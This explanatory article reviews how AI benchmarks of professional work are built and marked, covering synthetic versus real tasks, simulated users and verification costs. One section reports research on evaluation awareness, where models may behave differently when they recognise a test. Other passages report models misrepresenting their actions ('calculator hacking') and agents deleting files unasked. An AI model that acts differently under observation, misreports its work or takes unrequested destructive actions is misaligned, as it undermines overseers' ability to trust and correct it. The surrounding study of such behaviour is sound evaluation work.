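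Patwardhan and colleagues say that OpenAI paid GDPval's experts well, but don't give an amount. Brand and Burnham treat pay as a question of quality as well as fairness. They found the public examples from all three tests generally reasonable, but could not tell what nuance the task writers might have left out for lack of incentive to make the tasks realistic. An expert paid a flat fee per task, for instance, would earn the most for their time by choosing a job that is quick to explain.

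OpenAI has since looked for material closer to the original work. In January, the company was asking contractors to upload work from their past and current jobs so that it could test AI on real tasks, according to eWeek's *Inside OpenAI’s New Experiment* (2026). OpenAI made the request through Handshake AI, a training data supplier, and WIRED first reported it. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* adds that contractors had to supply the original request for the work along with the finished file. Tasks built from these pairs would avoid most of the doubt about where GDPval's tasks came from. But the files were also meant for training, so OpenAI would have to keep the ones it uses for testing out of the training data.

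Employees' files are riskier to collect than freelancers' samples, because the employer usually owns them. OpenAI told contractors to remove proprietary and personal information and gave them a tool for this called "Superstar Scrubbing". Legal experts cited by Storyboard18 said that relying on contractors to recognise what is confidential carries a considerable intellectual property risk. For example, a consultant would know to delete a client's name, but might not realise that a pricing formula in a hidden column was a trade secret.

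Some files also contain other people's confidential information. In the Columbia Journalism Review's *An AI company wanted to buy my reporting notes*, a journalist describes being approached by a "data procurement worker". A reporter can agree to sell a notebook, but the sources who spoke in confidence have not agreed to the sale. The regional managers whose emails are in the sales folder have not agreed to their use either.

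## When are invented or generated tasks good enough?

Inventing the sales company would remove most of these problems, but an invented job can differ from a real one in ways its maker doesn't notice. The methods used in benchmarks from 2026 range from having professionals act out a project to having AI models write tasks from public documents.

### Professionals act out a project

The data company Mercor made APEX-Agents with 256 experts in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Agents*, describe how the work went:

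1. Experts wrote a scenario that drew on projects they had done, such as consultants planning a wellness company's expansion abroad.
2. A team took roles such as partner and analyst, with one expert as the customer, and worked on the project for 5 to 10 days. They sent each other emails, did research, and produced spreadsheets, reports and slides.
3. Their files became a "world" for an AI agent to explore, with 166 files on average and applications for mail, chat, spreadsheets and so on.
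4. Experts wrote between 8 and 20 tasks for each world, each with a rubric and a reference solution.

There are 33 worlds and 480 tasks. People had tried to finish the projects, so much of the clutter in the folders probably came from their work without anyone having to plan it. An invented office is unlikely to be much more realistic than this.

The tasks are much smaller than the projects, though. In 422 of the 480 tasks, the agent only has to send back a message. In one, the agent has to calculate a company's price-earnings ratio to two decimal places, using the share price implied by a valuation model and the earnings in the annual accounts.

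Experts who had neither written nor reviewed the tasks then did 96 of them from scratch. This exposed minor problems in 10% of them, and the team checked the remaining tasks for the same problems. The experts took an average of 1.37 hours per task, compared with an estimated 1.70. This is good evidence that people can do the tasks, but weaker evidence that anyone would have asked for them.

### Simulated workplaces

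A cheaper method is to simulate the workplace in software. TheAgentCompany was an early example. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a simulated software company with 175 tasks, in which agents earn credit at weighted checkpoints. TheAgentCompany also had simulated coworkers for the agent to talk to.

*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, April 2026) comes from Zapier, which connects business applications to each other. Shepard and Salimans started from the outlines of customers' workflows, without the customers' data. They grouped similar workflows, gave the patterns to AI models as inspiration, and revised the resulting tasks many times for realism and difficulty. The tasks run on simulated versions of 47 applications, and a program checks the records in those applications at the end.

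In one task, a Zoom meeting clashes with a calendar event. The agent has to find the company's priority policy in a spreadsheet, mark the lower-priority one as rescheduled, and post a summary in a chat channel. It should also search the inbox for emails that override the policy, though the instruction doesn't include this step.

When tasks were too easy, Shepard and Salimans added irrelevant records, similar names or conflicting rules. To show that the tasks were still possible, they wrote hint sheets that listed the functions to call but not the values to enter. Even small models such as Claude Haiku passed around 80% to 100% of the tasks with the hints, while the best model at the time scored 9.9% without them. Haiku also scored 97% on a separate set of simple workflows. The 9.9% score therefore largely reflects how hard Zapier chose to make the test.

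The choice of workflows lowers it further. Clifton (2026) says in *Introducing AutomationBench* that Zapier picked the six business domains from the most common patterns among 3.7 million companies. Within those domains, the team looked for workflows that are difficult to set up and took its examples from customers who had sent negative feedback about Zapier's own agents. AutomationBench therefore represents the cases behind customer complaints better than it represents business automation in general.

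Koc and colleagues instead started from more than 10 million ordinary requests that users of personal AI assistants had agreed to share. A program grouped similar requests, and an AI model read 100 from each of the 250 largest groups. The model rejected 17 groups as incoherent and wrote a typical scenario for each of the others. Developers then invented a workspace of files to fit a scenario, and four other people reviewed each task. The 100 finished tasks follow what people ask for, but the files and the traps in them are invented.

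One of those tasks shows how an invented requirement can cause most of the failures. The request asks the assistant to choose a restaurant that suits a group's budget, diets and travel times, and to name the files that determined the choice. Across all models, 828 of 846 attempts chose the right restaurant, but only 220 passed, and 518 failed solely because they didn't name the right files. A user who only needed a restaurant would probably have been happy with most of the failed attempts.

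### Tasks from manuals and tutorials

*DeskCraft* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on desktop software, including programs for video editing and 3D modelling. The team collected 224 manuals and tutorials for 11 applications and sorted their contents into more than 120 kinds of operation. The simplest tasks use one operation, and the middle level chains two to four. For the longest tasks, the team took a professional workflow from a manual or tutorial and reduced it to a self-contained job with named input files and a product that a program can check.

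People who knew each application drafted the plan for checking its tasks, an AI model wrote the checking code, and a person and a model reviewed it. Of the 538 tasks, 152 include a simulated user, who may answer a question, interrupt halfway, or ask for changes after the agent has finished. The best agent passed 33.8% of the 386 tasks without a simulated user.

Manuals describe what software can do, so tasks based on them cover its features evenly, but they are a less reliable guide to what people do with it. A video editing tutorial starts with suitable footage and ends when the effect works. A working editor may get footage at the wrong frame rate from a client who dislikes the music and can't explain why. Models have also probably read many public tutorials in training.

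### Generating tasks from professional sources

VADE goes furthest in removing people from the process. It is a system of AI agents that makes tasks in finance, law, energy and medicine from public documents such as company filings and court records. Asking a model to write a hard question and its answer is easy, but the answer may be wrong. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *VADE*, therefore have the agents establish the answer first and write the question last:

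1. An agent looks for an analysis that the documents could support. A second search of the sources ties each step of it to an exact quotation.
2. Another agent reopens the documents and writes a reference analysis, with every calculation set out. A program confirms that the quotations exist and recalculates the figures.
3. A further agent, the reproducer, receives the quotations and a neutral description of the results needed, but not the results. It works them out for itself.
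4. A third party, also an agent, compares the two analyses item by item. It reopens the evidence even when they agree, in case both rest on the same mistake.
5. Only then does an agent write the question and the marking scheme, which lists required findings, acceptable alternatives and errors that fail an answer outright.
6. One reviewing agent sees only what a test-taker would see and judges whether the question has a unique answer. Another sees everything and checks that the question, the answer and the marking scheme agree.

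In one task, models had to judge whether SouthState, a bank that increased its allowance for credit losses (money set aside for loans that may go bad) by 33% in six months, had made riskier loans. The increase alone doesn't show this, because total loans grew by 39% over the same period and the allowance fell from 1.37% of loans to 1.31%. All six models that Chen and colleagues tested got this right but still failed the task. Three of them also said that acquisitions had caused the change in the allowance, which the sources don't establish.

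The first full runs produced 1,000 finance tasks and 372 law tasks. Two reviewers with finance backgrounds examined 186 of the finance tasks and found 174 (93.5%) sound. In nine of the other 12, the marking scheme included a requirement that wasn't in the question.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the elaborate procedure produced better tasks than a simpler one. They gave the same model the sources for 50 finished tasks and had it write a question, answer and marking scheme in one session. The answers were defective in 16 of the 50 tasks written this way, compared with 4 of the 50 from the full procedure.

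In another experiment, they replaced the reproducer with an inspector, a model that reads the reference analysis and looks for mistakes, and tested it on 133 defects that the reproducer had exposed. The inspectors found 57% of the defects, missed 32%, and flagged the right item for the wrong reason in the rest. They did worst when the analysis was consistent but the evidence also supported a different answer, missing 16 of 28 such cases. An agent that hasn't seen the official answer can arrive at the other one, whereas an inspector tends to follow the official reasoning. The experiment covered only defects that the reproducer had caught, so it can't show how many both methods miss.

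The order of writing seems to matter too. When agents wrote the question first, five of 20 attempts needed their requirements corrected, compared with one of the same 20 when they wrote it last. These samples are small, but all three results favour confirming the answer through an independent attempt before writing a question based on it.

### What invention buys

The main advantage of invented or generated tasks is that testers can control how hard they are and what counts as solving them. Irregular's *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites*, written by an AI security company in 2024, recommends that every evaluation have a known solution and that testers be confident no easier one exists. Otherwise, testers can learn little from a pass about how hard the problem was. For a real project, the tester knows one professional's solution and may not know what shortcuts the files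 allow.

Difficulty is still hard to control. In VADE, tasks with five or more items in the marking scheme had pooled pass rates between 33% and 40%, and the rates did not fall steadily as the number of items grew past 20. The difficulty came from judgments that change the conclusion, such as deciding which version of a disclosure applies.

Invented tasks can also cover situations that are rare or too dangerous to arrange. A tester relying on ordinary office records might wait years for one suitable case. Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) built some of the 240 teamwork tasks in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* from aviation and chemical accident reports. In one group of tests, a scripted teammate keeps pushing the model to take an unsafe shortcut. The teammate's lines are fixed, and the model's reply determines which one comes next, so every model faces comparable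 pressure.

Privacy is often the practical reason for inventing tasks. Wang, Maddi and colleagues (2026) explain in *SynAE* that companies replace their own records with synthetic ones because the originals contain sensitive data or because too few exist before a product launches.

Each generated task can cost little, but careful generation takes computation and repair work. The median VADE task took 24.4 million tokens, the units of text that models process, and at least 76.7% of the finished tasks had needed repairs. Generating tasks this way still takes far less professional time than having a team of bankers act out a project for a week.

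### What invented tasks get wrong

Task writers often discard tasks that current models can do. This keeps the test useful for longer, but the selection itself lowers the score. Suppose a model passes easy tasks 90% of the time and hard ones 30% of the time, and a writer drafts equal numbers of each. The model would score 60% on the drafts. If the writer keeps only the tasks that the model fails on a first attempt, 10% of the easy tasks and 70% of the hard ones remain, and the model's expected score on a new attempt at them is 37.5%.

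The effect is worse for the models used in the selection. Writers for APEX-Agents could test drafts on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro and revise them. Those three models scored between 18.3% and 18.4%, while Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, which were not available for testing drafts, led with 24.0% and 23.0%. Selection may explain part of the gap. But GPT-5.2 is also newer than GPT-5, and Grok 4, which was not available for testing either, scored only 15.2%.

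A model that generates tasks can't deliberately write one around a distinction it doesn't notice. When Chen and colleagues extended six tasks that VADE's main model had solved, the model reached the right core conclusion in all 12 runs. It first got core conclusions wrong when they built new tasks around its earlier mistakes. Other models, including Grok 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Opus 5, helped with some steps of the construction. These three ranked highest of the six models tested on finance, which may reflect that help or just greater skill at finance. A cleaner design would keep the tested models out of the construction.

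Invented problems also tend to be too neat. *BugPilot* (2025) used an AI agent to create software bugs in two ways. When the agent was told to insert a bug, the bugs were typically far simpler than real ones. When it was told to add a feature, it sometimes broke existing code by accident, and those bugs were harder to fix. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) describes a method that creates bugs by learning from real bug fixes in reverse. Its bugs were harder for the tested models than the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and people judged them more favourably than bugs from a model told to edit code. Matching the difficulty of real work is not enough, though, because a bug can be hard for reasons that rarely come up in practice.

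Missing context is the hardest problem to fix. AutomationBench tells the agent that a policy document exists, because otherwise following the document's odd rules would look like falling for a trick. A new employee at a real company learns many such rules only by breaking them. The experts in APEX-Agents could put some of this knowledge into their emails, but the customer they invented had no history with the firm.

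### Comparing real and synthetic versions

The best way to find out how much this matters is to test the same models on both kinds of task. Wang, Maddi and colleagues propose two measures for this. The first is the average gap in success rates,

D = (1/h) Σ |pⱼ(real) − pⱼ(synthetic)|

where h is the number of models and pⱼ is the success rate of model j. The second is the rank correlation, which is 1 if both tests put the models in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite.

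A synthetic test can match real scores less closely than another test and still rank models better. Suppose three models pass 30%, 50% and 60% of real sales-report tasks. On one synthetic test they score 50%, 70% and 80%, so the average gap is 20 points but the rank correlation is 1. On another they score 35%, 60% and 50%. The average gap is only about 8 points, but the test reverses the top two models and the rank correlation drops to 0.5. A buyer choosing between the models would prefer the first test because it ranks them correctly.

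Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared simulated customers with real people in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They used τ-bench, a test of customer service for an airline and a shop, in which an AI model normally plays the customer. They replaced the simulated customer with 451 people and kept the 165 tasks and the service agent the same. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated customers.

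The simulated customers were too helpful. They gave all their details at once, stayed polite and rarely complained. Of the messages from people, 29% were short, compared with 1% of those from GPT-4o. When Zhou and colleagues told a simulator to behave more like the people they had observed, it resembled them less overall. The people were also playing the role of customers, so actual customers may differ further.

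There is no simple correction for this. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that the agent's success rate on the shop tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Simulation overstated the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on the hardest ones.

Studies outside customer service mostly fit Hardt's argument that rankings carry over better than scores. *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (2026) compares four models on finding road debris in real and synthetic drone images. The same model came first in all 10,000 resamplings of each set. However, all four scored lower on the synthetic images, and the full ranking matched the real one in only 71% of the smaller samples. In *AgentSearchBench* (2026), by contrast, systems that search for suitable AI agents did notably worse on realistic queries, but the main types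 of system kept their order.

Synthetic tasks are less reliable for comparing closely matched models. *4DCodeBench* (2026) tests how well models reconstruct moving scenes in code, using 100 real and 100 synthetic scenes. On one measure, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were nearly equal on the synthetic scenes (0.90 and 0.88) but further apart on the real ones (0.85 and 0.78).

These results support using synthetic tests to identify a clear leader, but they give little reason to trust the scores themselves. None of the studies compares a real office project with an invented equivalent, which is the evidence needed to justify the invented projects in APEX-Agents.

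### When a model can recognise the test

Realism also matters in tests of behaviour, such as whether an agent admits a mistake or works around a safety check, because a model may behave better if it recognises that it is being tested. The ability to tell a test from real use is called evaluation awareness.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers trained on the internal activity of six models could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in all six. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model talked about being tested so often. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, argues that safety claims should specify which kind of awareness they measure. For instance, a model may be able to identify a test when asked, yet never bring it up or act on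 it.

In a study at OpenAI, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records in each group of traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. In its reasoning, it cited obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called solution.py.

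One of those evaluations was SWE-bench, so a task taken from real work can still look like a test. This may do little harm when measuring ability, since a model that recognizes a test usually has no reason to do badly, but it is a bigger problem when measuring honesty.

A model can detect a test from either the task or its surroundings. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, separates the two by using records of the institute's own staff working with Claude Code. If a strange request would also make a model suspicious in real use, the test still represents how the model would react to that request. Suspicion caused by a fake-looking file system is more misleading, because the model won't encounter that file system in real use.

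### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues avoid most of these cues by building the test from production traffic, conversations people have already had with a deployed model. They take a random sample, remove identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. AI graders count each kind of misbehaviour in the replies to forecast how common it will be after release. Once the model is public, the same graders check the forecast against real use.

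The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the results. Across the four releases, when the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's older test uses prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. On the kinds of misbehaviour that both methods covered, the new method was right 92% of the time and the older test 54%.

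For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were only about as accurate overall as assuming that nothing would change from the previous model, because many rates barely moved. The method also greatly underestimated "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the real product.

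Replay gets harder when an agent uses tools, since a new model may open different files or send different commands. For these cases, the team had another AI model imitate the tools' responses. This simulator had access to the original run, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services. A model asked to pick out the real run chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, almost exactly chance. When the simulator lacked those resources, the figure was 11.6%.

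Outsiders can make less accurate forecasts from public data. Forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. Other developers have also begun to use real traffic for comparison. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the Beam model mentions being tested when it responds to safety evaluations and to deployment prompts. The rates were similar except in tests of jailbreaks, in which users try to persuade a model to break its rules and suspicion may be the right response.

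These methods measure behaviour, not whether a spreadsheet is correct. The ChatGPT sample also left out business accounts and conversations with attached files, where much office work would be. Random samples tend to miss rare disasters. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it, so testers still need to invent emergencies.

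### What a synthetic score can support

How realistic a synthetic task must be depends on the claim it is meant to support. An invented company is enough to show that a model can handle returned goods in a sales export, provided that someone has derived the answer independently and the marking accepts every reasonable version of it. Someone who didn't write the task should also try it. If that person succeeds with the same files and the model keeps failing, the model has a real weakness, though perhaps one that rarely matters.

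The requirements are stricter for claims that one model is better than another. Neither model should have helped write or select the tasks, and the difference between the models should be large compared with the noise. Zhou and colleagues suggest running the broad comparison with simulated users, then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people to see whether the ranking holds. They suggest that the smaller set cover every domain and include both easy and hard tasks. The same approach would work with invented sales reports for the broad comparison and real ones for the smaller set.

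A claim about how often a model will succeed at real work depends almost entirely on the real sample. Suppose a model passes 80% of 400 invented reports and 60% of 40 real ones. The margin of error is about 4 points for the invented reports and 15 for the real ones. Adding another thousand invented reports would shrink the first margin but wouldn't improve the estimate for real reports, unless the tester also knew how success on particular invented reports relates to success on real ones. For claims about behaviour, the tester also has to show that the model doesn't behave differently in the test than in ordinary use, ideally by comparing the test with real traffic.

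## What makes a result cheap to verify?

With only 40 real sales reports, the margin of error was about 15 points. Collecting more reports would reduce it, but a person or a program has to check every report that every model produces. The effort this checking takes often determines how large a test of real work can be and which tasks it includes.

### When checking is easier than doing

A sudoku might take an hour to solve and a minute to check. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), calls this difference the asymmetry of verification. Some tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, take about as long to check as to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Similarly, a diet of bison and broccoli is easy to propose, but it would take years to learn whether it benefits people.

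In an essay mainly about training, Wei, an AI researcher, lists five conditions that make a task easy to verify. Wei argues that AI will improve fastest on tasks that meet these conditions, but the conditions also make a test easy to mark. Some of the examples are Wei's, and the others apply the conditions to the sales report and similar work.

| Condition | A task that meets it | A task that does not |
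| --- | --- | --- |
| Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is | Solving a sudoku | Choosing which changes in the sales figures deserve a sentence |
| Fast: checking one solution takes seconds | Answering a competition mathematics problem, if the checker has the answer key | Devising a healthier diet |
| Scalable: a tester can check many solutions at once | Writing a function that comes with automatic tests | Making an animated advertisement, which somebody has to watch |
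| Low noise: the verdict closely follows the quality | Adding up a quarter's orders | Writing a memo for managers who mark differently |
| Continuous: it is easy to rank many solutions | Finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 unit hexagons | Proving a theorem, where a proof either works or doesn't |

Most benchmarks don't meet the last condition, as Wei acknowledges. This matters more in training than in testing, because a tester can average passes and fails over many tasks.

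Easy checks often cover only part of what people want. Wei writes that a team of engineers would need years to build a site like Instagram, while any layperson could quickly verify that it works. A layperson could verify that the photos load, but not that the site keeps passwords safe or could handle a million visitors.

A narrow check can still be useful. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports that researchers at Columbia University audited 126 million references in 2.5 million papers by looking them up in databases. No team of people could have read that many references, and 91% of the problems the system flagged were real. But the lookup shows only whether the cited paper exists and matches its identifier, not whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

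Testers can also make checking easier by doing some of the work in advance, as in Wei's examples of an answer key for a mathematics contest and a good set of tests for a coding problem. *rethinking verifiability*, a blog post, separates problems that anyone can check directly from those that need privileged information, such as a known answer. The sales report has some of each. Anyone can check that its regional totals add up to the national total, but deciding whether the AI moved the misdated order to the right quarter is much easier with the analyst's workbook. Checking against a workbook works well in a test built on old reports, but the company can't do it for next quarter's report because nobody has written the answer yet.

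### Six kinds of check and their blind spots

Tests are the usual check for code. They run the finished software on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with the AI evaluation organisation METR, takes its expected results from an existing program. Tom Adamczewski, who works on MirrorCode, explained on Epoch AI's podcast that the AI receives the program's documentation and a copy it can run, but not the source code, and has to write a new program that behaves identically. The original gives the right output for any input, so the testers can move from tiny utilities to programs of 100,000 lines without making the marking much harder. However, tests miss any fault that shows up only on inputs nobody tried, and they are a poor guide to whether another programmer could maintain the code.

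When an agent books flights or updates customer records, the tester can inspect the system afterwards. *The Art and Science of Benchmarking Agents* (Vincent Chen, 2026) gives an example from τ-bench, the customer service test, in which an agent fails if it books the correct flight but breaks the fare rules. The check must therefore cover both the booking and the rules. It can only catch problems in the records that somebody thought to inspect. In APEX-Agents, Vidgen and colleagues found 36 runs out of 30,720 in which the agent deleted files, although it was never asked to. Checking only the requested spreadsheet would have missed those deletions.

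Comparison with a reference solution can be exact, or it can allow for small differences. Agents' Last Exam has a machining task in which a program samples 10,000 points on the surface of the simulated part and measures how far they lie from the reference part. Sun and colleagues give the formula:

score = 0.70 × (share of points within 0.3 mm) + 0.30 × (share within 2.0 mm)

A part with 80% of its points within 0.3 mm and 95% within 2.0 mm would score 0.845. If the cutting tool would collide with something on the way, the score is zero, no matter how good the shape is. Any such comparison is limited because it treats one professional's answer as correct. If the analyst had left the large order in the wrong quarter, an AI that moved it to the correct one would lose marks.

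An AI model can mark prose and images against a rubric, which a simple program usually can't, but it will overlook anything the rubric leaves out. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed rubrics for the Remote Labor Index and found that a deliverable could meet the listed criteria and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. Sun and colleagues add that the models used as judges change between releases, which could alter the rankings of the agents under test without anyone noticing.

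In a blinded expert comparison, a professional chooses between two deliverables without knowing who made them. Experts notice faults that nobody wrote down in advance, though they may still miss a wrong formula in a hidden column. Blinding is hard to maintain. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files in GDPval, but OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

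Testers can sometimes use an existing expert marking system. On the Epoch AI podcast, Greg Burnham pointed to the International Mathematical Olympiad, where two judges mark each solution with a detailed rubric and argue over their assessments. Google's AI solutions went through the same process anonymously. Few professions have such a thorough system for assessing ordinary work.

Finally, some results are easy to verify because a program can check them. A proof checker can confirm every step of a formal proof, although a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement means what people think it means. Each contributor to Epoch AI's collection of unsolved mathematics problems writes a program that verifies proposed solutions. Burnham says the bottleneck is finding problems that are unsolved, interesting and checkable in this way.

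Forecasts have the advantage that no model can have seen the answer beforehand. A common score is the squared error, (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so a single event is weak evidence of skill. The tester needs many events and has to wait until all their outcomes are known.

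Money earned shows that somebody wanted the result, but it also reflects luck, advertising and the state of the market, and nobody can rerun the same month with another model. Benchmarks that report dollars usually don't measure actual earnings. The Remote Labor Index, for example, adds up what clients originally paid freelancers for the projects that the AI passed, but no client paid for the AI's versions. By that measure, the best agent at launch, Manus, "earned" $1,720 of a possible $143,991. It passed 2.5% of the projects but earned 1.2% of the money, so it mostly succeeded on cheaper projects.

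### Check the outcome and leave the method open

A test can also check whether the AI followed a particular series of steps, which are easy to record and compare. But such a test can fail an agent that reaches the right result another way, such as by finding a price through the search box instead of the menu. Browserbase's *building verifiers for computer use agents* reports that the company had evaluated browser agents by defining the correct path through static websites step by step, and that this approach broke down as the models improved.

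Bercovich, in *What Makes a Good Terminal Bench Task*, gives similar advice to people writing tasks for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of work done through typed commands. The instruction should describe the end state clearly, as one would to a strong engineer, and the tests should check whether it was reached. If the task prescribes the method, good work done another way fails, and the instruction becomes a tutorial that makes the task easier.

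Some restrictions on how a task is done are part of the job, such as fare rules or a ban on emailing customer data. The tester can treat these as conditions on the outcome, state them in the instruction or the supplied policies, and check them separately.

Agents' Last Exam mostly follows this principle but sometimes departs from it. In one task, the AI must turn an orchestral recording into a printed score and a MIDI file using the notation program Dorico. It must also submit a screenshot of the score open in Dorico. If the screenshot is missing or invalid, the AI gets zero, even if every note is right. In a sound design task, a vision model checks a screenshot for evidence that the agent worked in music software. An employer might well need a project that a colleague can open and edit in that software. In that case it would be better to require the project file and check it, since a screenshot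 shows only that the program was open.

### How four tests of work mark their results

The four best-documented tests of professional and freelance work spend very different amounts of human time on marking.

| Test | Who or what checks | What counts as success | Checking for one model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPval | Experts in the occupation, comparing blind | An expert prefers the AI's deliverable or calls a tie | 1,980 comparisons of over an hour each |
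| Remote Labor Index | Three trained raters, by majority vote | A reasonable client would accept the AI's deliverable as the commissioned work | 720 ratings of up to 20 minutes each |
| APEX-Agents | An AI model | The output meets every criterion | About 15,600 automatic verdicts |
| Agents' Last Exam | Mostly programs | Full marks | One automatic score per attempt |

For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues ran each model three times on each of the 220 published tasks, and three experts graded each result. At an hour per comparison, grading one model would take roughly a working year of expert time. The real total may be lower, because experts sometimes ranked more than two deliverables together.

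OpenAI also trained an automatic grader, based on GPT-5, to imitate the experts. To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues gave each verdict a number: 1 for preferring the AI's deliverable, 0 for preferring the human's and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between an expert's verdict H and the automatic verdict A is

1 − |H − A|

averaged over all the results. The automatic grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time on this measure, and experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time.

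This measure gives half credit for near misses, so a gap of five points matters more than it might seem. If experts called a tie in 15% of comparisons, a grader that always answered "tie" would score 57.5%. The automatic grader also agreed less well with experts on OpenAI's more capable models, which is a concern because OpenAI runs the test. It could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, for reasons such as having no internet access or being able to run only Python code. Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider it a full substitute for experts. It seems good enough for spotting large changes between versions of a model, but the rate of agreement between experts suggests that even a single expert's verdict is a weak basis for judging one deliverable.

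For the Remote Labor Index, each rater reads the brief, looks through the input files and compares the AI's deliverable with the freelancer's. The rater decides whether the AI's version is unacceptable, as good, or better, and writes a justification. Raters know which deliverable is the freelancer's. Brand and Burnham note that little is known about how testers, in this test and in GDPval, get experts to judge as a paying customer would instead of reacting to superficial qualities.

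Mazeika and colleagues report that raters agreed 94.4% of the time on whether the AI completed the project. Nearly all deliverables failed, however, so even two raters who each accepted a random 3% of them would agree 94% of the time (0.03² + 0.97² = 0.942). The figure therefore can't show whether raters recognise the rare good deliverable. Agreement on projects that at least one rater accepted would be more informative. Mazeika and colleagues also audited every deliverable marked as successful, which guards against false passes but not false fails. They expect agreement to fall as AI work improves and its faults become subtler.

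The raters also compared pairs of AI deliverables to decide which came closer to success. This provides some information about failures, which matters because the best agent passed about six of the 240 projects and the worst passed about two. But raters agreed on only 56.9% of these comparisons, and random guessing among the three options would produce 33% agreement.

APEX-Agents saves time by splitting grading into smaller questions. Experts wrote roughly four criteria per task, each a short statement that is true or false, and included only those essential to the job. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, receives the task, the agent's output, a log of the changes it made and a single criterion, but not the steps the agent took. Its verdicts matched 98.5% of 747 human labels. A person spending two minutes on each verdict would need about 520 hours per agent.

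Requiring an attempt to meet every criterion to pass makes the test strict. The leading agent met 39.5% of the criteria in an average task but passed only 24.0% of attempts. The pass rate suits work such as a valuation, where one wrong input spoils the result. The share of criteria met is a better measure of how much a person would have left to fix.

Agents' Last Exam checks 93.2% of its workflows with programs and the other 6.8% with an AI model. The program usually checks a basic requirement first, such as whether the file opens, and measures quality only if that requirement is met. When a model judges, it answers narrow questions, such as whether a texture has visible seams, and a program combines the answers. Sun and colleagues reject any task whose only proposed check is to ask a model whether the result looks right. The programs can also be wrong, and Scale AI's *verifier design for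 cua* examines flaws in such checks.

### Can AI do the expensive reading?

One wrong total is enough to reject a workbook. Finding it may take an hour, but a manager can confirm it in a minute once somebody has pointed it out. If an AI model could find the errors reliably, marking would take much less of a person's time, because they would only have to confirm what the model found.

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) measured how well AI models detect errors in economics papers. Their project had used AI to write 1,000 papers evaluating government policies, far too many to review by hand. They drew up a list of error types called CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects) and tested 80 AI configurations on papers with known errors. Their main measure is recall, the share of true errors that a verifier detects.

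The first reasoning models, 18 months before the study's September 2026 version, found about 30% of the errors. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July a model called Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The lowest price for finding half of the errors fell by a factor of about 90 within a year, and the price for finding a fifth of them fell by a factor of more than 400 in eight months.

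The 99% recall applies to papers with a single error, and recall drops when a paper contains several. Recall also doesn't measure false alarms, since a verifier that flagged every sentence would find every error. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott examined the validity of findings from an earlier model, so there is no figure for how many objections from the model with 99% recall were justified. The models' stated confidence was too unreliable to use in deciding which papers could skip human review. The benchmark covers only the kinds of error on the list.

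Even so, a 99% detection rate would change how a tester should organise the marking of the sales reports. If the AI names three possible errors in each report and the manager needs five minutes to check each one, that takes 15 minutes, compared with an hour to read the whole report. The manager should still read a random sample in full to find out what the AI misses. The approach probably carries over best to deliverables like the economics papers, where claims can be traced to data, and worst to advertisements and logos, which may fail without containing a specific error.

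### What checking adds to the bill

The cost of testing one model is roughly

total = building + tasks × runs × (running + checking)

Building covers finding the tasks, cleaning them and writing any checks. The tester pays for it once, while the other costs return with every model. For the Remote Labor Index, assume that three raters each spend the full 20 minutes on every deliverable. Checking then takes one hour of human time per project:

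240 projects × 1 run × 1 hour = 240 hours

That is six working weeks for each model. The raters actually averaged 11.4 minutes, which reduces the total to about 137 hours. Even at that speed, rating eight attempts per project would take almost 1,100 hours, so tests with human raters seldom measure reliability.

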